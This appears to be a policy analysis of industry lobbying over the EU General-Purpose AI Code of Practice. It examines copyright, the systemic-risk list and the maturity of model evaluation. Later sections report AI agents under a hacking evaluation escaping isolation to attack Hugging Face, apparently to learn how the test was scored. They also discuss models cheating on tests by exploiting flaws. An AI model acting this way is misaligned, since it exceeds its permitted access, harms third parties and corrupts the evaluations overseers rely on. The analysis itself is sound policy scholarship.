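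Rightsholders also lost commitments to public disclosure. The second draft would have committed providers to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, while the third only encouraged them to. COMMUNIA noted in July that providers would also no longer have to publish how they detect owners' reservations of rights, and could instead help affected rightsholders get that information. In a statement on the website of the publishers' association STM, rightsholders said that having no Code would be better than the third draft.

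The companies got rid of the dataset check, but the final text gave them firmer duties elsewhere in the copyright chapter. NEMO, a network of museum organisations, reported in *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* that most copyright measures went from "best" or "reasonable" efforts to firm commitments. William Fry also found that providers now had to take technical steps to prevent infringing output, whereas before they only had to reduce the risk.

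### Whether the Code went beyond the Act

The companies' general legal complaint was that the Code went beyond the law it was supposed to explain. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft told member states that its requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act", and Meta was saying the same in public. The European Commission answers that the Code cannot impose obligations, because it is voluntary and only helps companies meet those they already have.

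The Commission is formally right that a company that doesn't sign owes nothing under the Code. But that company must still explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, and the Commission suggests comparing them with the Code's. If the Code contained a measure that went further than the Act, a company that hadn't adopted it would have to explain the gap. So companies had an interest in what the Code required even if they never meant to sign.

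It is arguable whether the copyright measures went too far. The Act requires "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright" and does not mention due diligence on other people's datasets, but a compliance policy that ignored where purchased data came from would not accomplish much. Article 53 and the copyright directive support arguments either way, and no discovery about AI risk would settle the question. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that mismatches between the two texts also concerned a member of the European Parliament, whose separate complaint led the Ombudsman to ask the Commission for more clarity.

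The industry also resisted other parts of the Code, including the list of systemic risks that providers must assess and the requirement for external evaluation (testing by people independent of the company). One participant, who represented an AI governance non-profit, told the investigators that the pushback on external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

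That is one anonymous judgement from before the last round of drafting, and it concerns how hard companies pushed, not how good their arguments were. Still, someone who works on AI governance would probably notice resistance to external evaluation more readily than resistance on copyright, so any bias would likely lead them to understate the resistance on copyright. BusinessEurope's paper, from the opposing side, also treats copyright as decisive. If both are right, the hardest lobbying over the Code was about legal exposure and access to data, and had little to do with the immaturity of the science.

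### Threats not to sign, and pressure from Washington

Companies had some leverage over the Code because it was voluntary and would achieve little if the largest of them didn't sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the Code would be "a joke" without their signatures, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give companies enough to get them to sign. Early in 2025, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

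Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating its own power. Under the Act, it could give the Code general validity with an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts itself. The Code would then be the official yardstick for every provider, including those that had refused to sign. They argued that officials had come to treat the signatures of large US companies as the measure of success, which encouraged those companies to withhold them.

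The US government also applied pressure. According to the April investigation, Vice-President JD Vance warned at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that European regulation could "kill" the technology. The same month, the Trump administration issued an executive order threatening tariffs on governments that taxed or fined large US technology companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, promised in Paris that the EU would apply the Act in an "innovation-friendly" way and that the Code would create no "extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the draft a week earlier, so she was responding to them at least as much as to Vance.

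In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission about the Code. Bloomberg reported that the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the Act. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the letter had arrived, according to Kroet. The press accounts describe an objection to the burden on companies and mention no doubts about whether systemic risks exist or can be measured. Weeks later, the Commission missed its 2 May deadline, but the explanation on record is that stakeholders had asked for more time.

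Observers disagreed about how closely US companies followed the US government. Nemitz and Oueslati believed that some were refusing to sign the code to show support for Washington. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that an AI Office official saw no such shift and said US companies remained "very proactive" in the drafting after the change of administration. Most of the large US developers eventually signed, which fits the official's account better.

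### Who signed and on what terms

When the final Code came out, Virkkunen invited all providers to sign it and called it "aligned with their needs", in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reports that, in the first reactions, CCIA Europe still considered the burden disproportionate, and Meta, Google and OpenAI said they needed to study the text.

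Kroet (2025) reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that 26 companies had signed by 1 August, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, announced that Google would sign but warned that the Act and the Code risked slowing Europe's development and use of AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. The Commission does not explain why the list is shorter than in 2025, though companies may withdraw at any time.

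xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. If doubts about the science of evaluation had been xAI's main difficulty with the Code, this was the chapter to refuse, since it is the only one that deals with systemic risk and model evaluation.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. It called the Code a brake on innovation and accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path" in its AI policy, Kroet reported. These objections to the direction of European policy match what Meta had said about overreach during the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the final text, and took this as proof that the content made no difference. But Meta's lobbyist had attached a condition in early 2025, and in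 July the company still described itself as undecided, so the decision was probably less settled than they suggest. Meta has since signed a separate code under the Act, on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

The European Commission said the AI Office would be lenient with signatories in the first year. If a signatory did not carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and would not "reproach" it for violating the Act. Elsewhere the Commission said more cautiously that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such a company to have broken its commitments. It explained that the Code had appeared only recently, and cited the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time.

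With this, the Commission conceded part of the readiness argument, since a company can hardly rebuild its security in 23 days. But it did not move any legal date, and its assurances of good faith cover only signatories. The promise also protected signatories less than it seems to, because the Commission could not have fined anyone in that first year anyway. Signatories presumably benefited mainly by entering the enforcement period without a year of alleged violations behind them.

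The European Commission warned that companies that did not sign the code would have to justify their own measures. It said they might also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about what they were doing.

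## The argument that systemic risks were not yet established

Besides copyright, companies contested the Code's list of systemic risks, which tells providers of the most advanced models what dangers to look for. A company that thought those dangers were unproven could have objected to the list on that ground. The argument would run like this:

1. The law should make a company assess a risk only if there is evidence that the risk is real.
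2. For some of the listed risks, that evidence doesn't exist yet.
3. Those risks should therefore leave the mandatory list, or the duty to assess them should wait.

### Who made the argument

Meta came closest to arguing that systemic risks were not yet established, but only in October 2025, three months after the final Code was published. It told the Commission that the systemic risks behind the rules "have not materialised". Companies made different arguments in their papers on the drafts of the Code.

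*Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential paper from a group of unnamed model providers, contains seven pages of objections to the second draft. The providers complained that parts of the draft went beyond the Act, that the paperwork was excessive, and that some measures were infeasible or would expose trade secrets. They did not claim that any listed risk lacked evidence. They thought the Code should encourage external assessment only if a provider lacked the expertise to assess the model itself and could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. With the second condition, they accepted that the burden of proof was on the provider, so missing evidence would count as a reason to assess the model.

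Microsoft sent the German economics ministry a two-page summary of its objections in February 2025 and a longer paper on the third draft in April, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. In the summary, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected to rigid rules, duplicated reports and duties that it thought belonged to the makers of AI systems. It also warned that reporting every six months would take engineers and researchers away from safety work, which suggests that it did not doubt the danger.

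Trade associations mostly complained about the burden. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) objected to costly reporting and compliance duties that it thought could hold back investment (*Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Twelve digital associations wrote in an open letter that the third draft of the Code of Practice still required too much reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. When the final text appeared, Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, wanted changes to testing duties that it considered very broad and vaguely worded.

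The claim that the risks were unproven played very little part in the comments that became public. But companies kept many of their comments confidential, and some may have made the argument to the chairs in the closed workshops.

### How the list changed

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

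The second draft divided risks into two levels. Providers had to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" but could choose whether to address "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to infrastructure, public security and fundamental rights. The second draft kept large-scale illegal discrimination on the mandatory level, and the third draft moved it to the optional one. In their introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs described their work as mainly streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text.

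| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks | One of six systemic risks, as "persuasion and manipulation" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Mandatory | Mandatory, but only if "large-scale" and "harmful" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Mandatory |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Not among the four specified risks, but providers must consider it when they look for others | One of the four specified risks |

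The other three specified risks in the final Code are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Providers must always treat these four as systemic. They must also follow a structured process to identify any other systemic risks from their model, and that process covers fundamental rights. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) doubt that this indirect route will ensure that providers deal with discrimination in practice, because the Code concentrates so clearly on the four specified risks.

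### Why companies wanted discrimination off the list

Lack of evidence was a weak argument for removing discrimination as a risk, because AI systems were already known to discriminate by 2025. Journalists had exposed biased systems in European welfare offices, although those were mostly purpose-built programs rather than general-purpose models. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of scientists published in January 2025, also recorded new evidence of subtler bias in general-purpose systems.

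Google and Microsoft nevertheless asked national governments, in identical words, to support moving large-scale discrimination to the optional level, Corporate Europe Observatory found. The investigation doesn't give their reason, but *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, written by providers, gives one for the move. It argues that large-scale discrimination is "not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities" but depends on context and on how the model is deployed in a finished system, which makes it "especially difficult to measure at the model layer".

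Google and Microsoft very probably had the same reason. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a phrase about the burden of proof in copyright law from their papers. The joint paper contains the same phrase, so the texts seem to share a source. In April, Microsoft used almost the same sentence about harmful manipulation in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*.

The providers also had some encouragement from the drafters. According to their paper, the chairs had used the open questions on the feedback form for the second draft to raise the possibility of removing discrimination.

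The providers' objection is mainly about legal scope and secondarily about measurement. It does not depend on a lack of evidence that discrimination happens. If a researcher had proved that a leading model was marking down thousands of qualified women who applied for jobs, the providers could still have replied that older models do the same, and that the recruiter who used the model to rank applicants was responsible. A perfect test for bias would have resolved the complaint about measurement but not the legal objection.

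Microsoft also objected on legal grounds to keeping harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, because Article 5 of the Act already bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques. It wanted the Code only to encourage providers to consider manipulation. The chairs kept manipulation on the list, although they had moved discrimination off it after companies made nearly the same argument about discrimination.

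### What makes a risk specific to advanced models

The providers' legal objection depends on how one reads the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. Hacker and colleagues describe three readings.

A strict reading would include only kinds of risk that older models don't pose at all. That would exclude much of the list, since older models can also help someone carry out a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign. A generous reading would cover any risk that comes from an ability the most advanced models have, even an ordinary one such as writing text, so discrimination would easily qualify. The middle reading covers risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the middle reading fits the law best, because the Act ties high-impact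 capabilities to computing power and benchmark performance.

If an older model raises an amateur's chance of breaking into a hospital's network from 1% to 2%, and a new model raises it to 20%, then under the middle reading the risk is specific to advanced models, because it is much greater with the new one. If both models also score job applicants with foreign-sounding names 5% lower than equally good applicants, that bias may harm far more people than the hacking. But it is not specific to advanced models, because the new model is no worse than the old one.

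In the studies that Hacker and colleagues review, feedback from people or other AI models during training can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. They call the overall findings mixed but still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more. This reasoning is weaker than the rest of their analysis because the Act requires a link to capabilities. Trust may well come from a model's capabilities, but wide use depends mostly on commercial success.

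A harm can be well documented and still fail the middle reading. Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are an example. Hacker and colleagues cite Chelli and colleagues (2024), who found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. It is hard to call a problem specific to the best models if it shrinks as models improve. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow argument for including hallucinations, which is that a capable model's errors may be more convincing.

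### The lawmakers' objection and the case for a narrow list

In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act sent a letter of protest to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the letter to seven members of the European Parliament who had steered the Act through Parliament for their political groups. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes it to eight current and former members.

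The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) says that risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks, and that providers of the most powerful models have to assess and mitigate them. It calls reinterpreting an agreed law through a Code of Practice "dangerous, undemocratic". According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), its signatories asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

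The lawmakers had a good point, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. A code that made all such risks optional would be hard to reconcile with that definition. But the definition also requires a link to high-impact capabilities, and the letter's examples don't establish one. The lawmakers worried that a leading provider might adopt extreme political positions or make it easier for foreigners to interfere in an election. A company with millions of users could do a lot of damage in these ways even if its model were mediocre.

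The lawmakers and the companies made the same kind of legal objection to the Code. The companies said it went further than the Act, while the lawmakers said it fell short. Neither objection depended on whether the science had established the risks.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that under the Act systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and that a model used as the foundation for many products amplifies existing harms. The providers had rejected this reasoning in their joint paper, saying that measuring a model's reach "conflates user volume with model-specific risk". The Digital Services Act supports CDT's position, at least for online platforms. It identifies the largest platforms by their number of users and, as Hacker and colleagues note,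 requires them to assess discrimination as a systemic risk.

There are good practical reasons for a narrow list. Before releasing a model, its developer can test whether it gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent, but can't know which customers will use it to rank CVs or what instructions they will give it. The Act's rules for hiring software already apply to the company that makes the software. Defenders of the third draft also argued that a shorter list would make compliance easier, because companies could build on safety frameworks that many of them already had. But most of those frameworks paid little attention to bias, so what the law covered would have depended on the companies' existing priorities.

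The practical case is also weaker when many products share one model. If 200 firms recruit with tools built on a model that slightly underrates applicants from one group, those applicants face the same bias at every firm. Each firm can check its own tool, but only the model's developer can correct the shared cause for all of them at once. Sparing developers from evaluating every possible use of a model is reasonable, but it doesn't justify sparing them a basic test for bias.

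### Whether evidence has to come first

The argument's first premise conflicts with the Act, which covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects and requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks. Assessing a risk is also one of the main ways to find out whether it is real. If proof had to come first, developers would have no duty to look for it, even though they have the best access to their own models.

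Some threshold is still necessary, or the law could require companies to test for any imaginable disaster. The word "reasonably" sets one, although the Act doesn't say how high it is. A sensible minimum would be that somebody can explain step by step how the harm would happen, and that existing models can already do some of the steps.

A vague threshold can help companies too. Under the third draft, a provider had to deal with discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 asked in Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation, "But what is foreseeable?" She expected providers to decide that for themselves.

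The premise is more convincing for the more burdensome measures. A few weeks of testing is a modest burden, even for a danger that may not exist, but a company could fairly ask for stronger evidence before it had to keep a finished model off the market.

In the paper it sent to the German economics ministry in April 2025, Microsoft recommended removing from the Code the obligation to record and report near-misses, in which something goes wrong but causes no serious harm. It considered the scope unclear and said that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. That is a fair reading of the Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents. But near-misses are among the best sources of evidence about rare disasters, and a regulator that hears only about confirmed incidents will find it much harder to establish a risk before the harm occurs. Anyone who thinks there is too little evidence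 therefore has a reason to keep near-miss reports.

### The evidence in 2025 and in 2026

In 2025 the evidence for the listed risks was uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), several developers released models that year with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This suggests that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, especially since the warning came from the companies that had built the models, but it doesn't prove that a novice could have succeeded.

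There was much less evidence for loss of control than for discrimination. The January 2025 report recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, and experts disagreed about whether later systems would have them. The Code's third draft kept loss of control on its list and moved discrimination to the optional level. If the amount of evidence had determined the list, loss of control would have been the more obvious one to remove.

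Stronger evidence on cyberattacks arrived in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) stated that a swarm of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

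The attack shows that AI models can break into a real company's systems without being told to. It is less clear whether the attack was a *systemic* harm in the Act's sense, which would require a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. The attack is also partial evidence for loss of control, because the agents did something OpenAI had not intended. However, OpenAI moved to contain them after it identified them, and researchers worry most about systems that people cannot bring back under control. The "Critical" rating is OpenAI's own judgement of what a model can do, and a model can receive it without having caused any harm. Neither the attack nor the rating is evidence about chemical or biological weapons.

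The attack in July 2026 showed that anyone who predicted in 2025 that AI models would not carry out serious cyberattacks was wrong. Meta's statement that the systemic risks had not materialised was about the past, so a later attack cannot make it false. The attack also cannot show how strong the evidence was in 2025, and a forecaster who thought such an attack unlikely then was not necessarily mistaken.

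The attack does weaken the first premise as a rule for making policy. If the EU had waited for proof of a serious cyberattack by an AI model, the duty to assess that risk would have begun only after one had happened. Waiting was also unnecessary, because the Code's drafters had listed cyber offence as a risk in November 2024, 20 months before the attack. Still, the duty may not have made anyone safer. OpenAI had signed the Code, and the obligations for new models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission's power to enforce those obligations was due to begin three weeks later.

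## The argument that model evaluation was not yet reliable

A company can accept that an AI model might be dangerous and still doubt that anyone can tell whether it is. In April 2025, Microsoft told the German economics ministry that "AI evaluation science and standards are nascent". That complaint justifies a delay only if three things are true: current tests measure dangerous capabilities poorly, the Code of Practice makes companies depend on those tests, and a duty that depends on poor tests should wait, or be loosened, until better tests exist.

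The tests vary widely in method and duration. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a company can run one in an afternoon. In red-teaming, people try for days or weeks to get a model to misbehave. An uplift study takes even longer. Researchers give the model to some novices but not others, then compare how far the two groups get with a task such as a laboratory procedure. The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed all three as suitable methods, and providers were to use a range of them.

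### What companies said about the tests

Microsoft made its remark in a passage on external evaluation in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It added that few experts could assess systemic risks from outside a company, and that nobody had fully worked out how to tell whether an external test was valid. It asked the drafters to make external assessment optional, but not to suspend the evaluations that companies run themselves.

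Microsoft relied on those evaluations elsewhere in the same paper. The third draft would have required providers to send the AI Office a forecast of a new model's capabilities and risks four weeks after notifying it of the model. Microsoft objected that this would usually be before it had finished its evaluations, which it said allow "a much clearer and more useful look into a model's risk profile". If the science is too young to show that external tests are valid, it is also too young to show that internal ones are, even if Microsoft trusted its own tests more because its staff know the model better. The company also has an interest in the results of its own tests.

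Microsoft's most concrete complaint about measurement concerned languages. Under the third draft, providers were expected to evaluate multilingual models in the major European languages. Microsoft replied that the tools for measuring systemic risks outside English were too limited to use at scale, and wanted to test only the languages a provider claims to support. The limitation is plausible, but the proposed remedy is weak. A model may be good enough at Bulgarian to help a Bulgarian hacker even if its provider doesn't claim to support the language, and its safeguards may work less well in Bulgarian than in English.

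Microsoft had also written about external evaluation in February, in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. It objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, along with computing power and engineering support, because this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms". The objection was about industry custom more than science. External evaluation was already happening, since the custom Microsoft described was to give selected assessors access under strict conditions, before or after release.

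Google opposed mandatory external assessment without mentioning the state of the science. Its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper on the second draft that it entered in the German lobby register, argued that the requirement contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, might expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. The paper did call some of the draft's safety requirements "technically unsound", but did not say which. It also said that "independent testing should be preferred", without explaining how this would differ from the third-party assessment Google was opposing.

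The trade associations had other concerns. In December 2024, CCIA Europe complained that the second draft of the Code would jeopardise trade secrets and even "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models", and that the drafters were rushing. Bitkom found the testing duties in the final Code vague, a problem that clearer wording could fix. Meta was the other company to emphasise the state of the science, but not until October 2025, when it told the Commission that the field had no agreed metrics or thresholds.

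Even Microsoft's request did not depend on the science being immature. In the same paragraph of its April paper, the company argued that external assessment "goes beyond the scope of the AI Act", because Recital 114 in the Act's preamble lets providers choose between internal and external testing. That objection would have applied however reliable the tests became. On its own, the immaturity of the science would have supported only part of the request, since it is a fair reason to let companies choose among methods and assessors but a weaker one for letting them avoid external assessment altogether.

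The legal objection had support outside the industry. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers cited external evaluation as a leading example of how the Code's third draft added to the Act. He argued that a Code meant to explain the Act's duties should not create new ones, but took no position on whether the requirement was reasonable.

Other groups wanted more external evaluation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, stated in the same German register that the Code should make testing by qualified, independent third parties mandatory (*Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes*, 2025). *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with researchers and civil society, welcomed the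 requirement for external evaluation of some models. It argued that outsiders add expertise and make people more willing to trust the results.

### External evaluation from draft to draft

The drafters knew the field was young. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first draft as a "raw, first attempt" in a "still nascent field". The draft contained many open questions for participants, including how to tell whether an evaluation method suits a given model and risk, and what the "gold standard" of scientific rigour should be.

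The requirement for external evaluation nevertheless became firmer over the four versions.

| Version | External evaluation |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Evaluators may be "internal or external", but qualified third parties validate key results, especially for the most severe risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Providers tell the AI Office whether and how external assessments informed the decision to release a model, and include reports by assessors who reviewed it before release |
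| Third draft, March 2025 | Providers obtain an external assessment before release, and a further measure covers assessment afterwards |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Independent external evaluators test the model, with two exemptions |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also made allowances for uncertainty, which the companies' papers mostly left out. The considerations for listing a systemic risk included whether methods to assess it "exist or can reasonably be developed", and whether somebody had already shown that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. These considerations were meant to exclude risks that nobody could measure at all. The draft would also have required providers to document where an assessment fell short of full rigour, and to state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold.

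According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, the final Code lets a provider skip external evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance is already established. A provider can also skip it if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator.

These exemptions closely resemble a proposal Microsoft made in April. It suggested that the Code encourage external assessment before release when three conditions were met together: the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them itself, and qualified assessors were available. The final Code has counterparts to the conditions on additional risk and available assessors, but not to the one on in-house expertise, which mattered most to the largest developers. A company with hundreds of safety researchers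 would hardly ever have admitted to lacking expertise, so Microsoft's version would rarely have led it to use an outside assessor. The resemblance doesn't prove that Microsoft's paper shaped the text, since other providers had made similar proposals months earlier.

The exemption for missing evaluators addresses the complaint about scarcity because it lets a company release a model without qualified evaluators if there are too few to test it. This removes the bottleneck that worried Google, but it also gives companies a reason not to search hard for evaluators.

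The exemption for similar models is more troubling if the tests are poor, because similarity is judged partly by benchmark scores. Suppose outside evaluators find a company's model safe in January. In June the company releases a successor with similar benchmark scores and skips the external evaluation. The successor may be much better at hacking, and if the benchmarks can't detect the improvement, it will be released without any outsider having tested it. If benchmarks are unreliable, that is a reason to narrow the exemption.

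### How good the tests were

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to compare common benchmarks with the Code. It came out in August 2025, a month after the Code's final text, and examined how many of the benchmarks' questions relate to the capabilities and tendencies that developers are to consider under the Code.

The researchers first checked the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, was by far the largest benchmark. The researchers left out coding and mathematics tests, which they considered less relevant to safety.

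There were too many questions to sort by hand, so Prandi and colleagues used an AI model. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies on the Code's list. Three models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels best matched the experts', to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

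In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. A question could count in more than one category. Only 31 of the 194,955 questions concerned offensive hacking, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

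Prandi and colleagues also grouped the capabilities and tendencies under the Code's four specified risks. The right-hand column shows how little of each total comes from questions on the central capability.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
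| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation greatly overstates coverage, because almost all of the questions behind it test factual accuracy or social bias. A wrong date in a history exam would therefore count as evidence about a model's ability to manipulate voters. The small figure for loss of control also overstates coverage. Of the 844 questions, 813 fall under "misalignment with human intent", and most of those are exam questions about ethical theories, which a model can answer correctly while still disobeying its operator.

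These figures show that a company could not comply with the Code by reporting its scores on general benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence that no adequate tests existed, because the researchers did not include tests built to find dangerous capabilities. Their survey of company documents lists one such set of tests, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but it is not among the six benchmarks the researchers analysed. Counting questions is also a poor way to judge tests of hacking, because one exercise in which a model has to break into a simulated company network may reveal more about its abilities than a thousand multiple-choice questions about computer security would.

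Purpose-built tests also have problems, which got worse as models improved. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures an AI model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. In working time, that range runs from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks.

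Cheating here means getting the required result by exploiting a flaw in the test. A tester might count such a run as a failure because the model didn't do the task. But finding the flaw may have taken considerable skill, so someone worried about hacking could reasonably count it as a success. METR itself did not consider the figures robust. The time horizon measures general ability, not any one danger, but the same difficulty arises in tests of dangerous capabilities. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how their hacking test was scored.

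Tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. They overstate it if the model was trained on the answers, and Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks. They understate it if the testers don't know how to get the best out of the model, so the first draft of the Code asked providers to give evaluators enough time, computing power and access, and to use the best available techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Success on a test whose answers were kept out of the training data is fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt.

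The companies that called evaluation immature in 2025 were largely right. Events have supported that claim more than they have supported Meta's claim that systemic risks had not materialised.

### Whether poor tests justify a delay

The Code makes providers depend partly on tests. Under the first draft, they would also have gathered evidence that required no testing of the model, such as forecasts and studies of competitors' models. They would then have monitored the model after release and repeated the evaluations at least every six months, using "newer and improved" ones where possible. Repeating the evaluations would have given providers another chance to find a dangerous ability they had missed.

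A company can meet the Act's state-of-the-art standard even if the best available evaluation methods are poor, but the demand for "standardised protocols" is harder to satisfy. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) pointed out before the Act took effect that its provisions on general-purpose models still needed technical standards to make compliance practical. The paper also found that, because of the compute threshold, a developer could take on extra duties by measuring its model's uncertainty more carefully. One way to estimate how far a model's answers can be trusted is to train several copies, typically five, and see where they disagree. If a single copy takes 3 × 10^24 operations, five take 1.5 × 10^25, which is enough for the law to presume systemic risk. But lawmakers could fix this by changing how they count computing power,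 without delaying the obligations.

A delay would also do little to reduce reliance on poor tests. Developers already use them to decide what to release and with which safeguards, as several did in 2025 when they added protections against biological misuse. Without the evaluation duty, these companies would presumably keep using the same tests. The AI Office would have less right to see the results, and a company that preferred not to test could stop.

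METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that models can become harder to evaluate as they become more capable, so if the duty had to wait for tests that work well on the latest models, it might never begin.

Uncertainty can also be a reason for more caution. Suppose a company decides that a model needs strong safeguards once it can complete eight of the ten steps in a simulated attack on a power grid. Its latest model completes five. If the testers are confident that better prompting would add one step at most, the company can release the model without the safeguards. If the tests are so crude that the true number might be nine, the company should add them now. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* took this approach to the worst risks. It would have required providers to explain why their safeguards would reduce such a risk to an acceptable level, "accounting for a margin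 of safety".

If the model really can complete only five steps, a company that used a wide margin has paid for safeguards it didn't need, and its product may be less useful to customers. But these drawbacks give the company a good reason to invest in better tests, because a more precise test would let it use a smaller margin. Postponing the duty weakens that incentive.

A better argument against the duty is that bad measures can do harm once a law or code has fixed them. Microsoft made part of this argument in February 2025. The second draft would have required companies to commit a set percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment, and Microsoft warned that this could lock in current methods when companies ought to be automating them. A company that invented a tool to do a month of red-teaming overnight might have appeared to be neglecting risk assessment.

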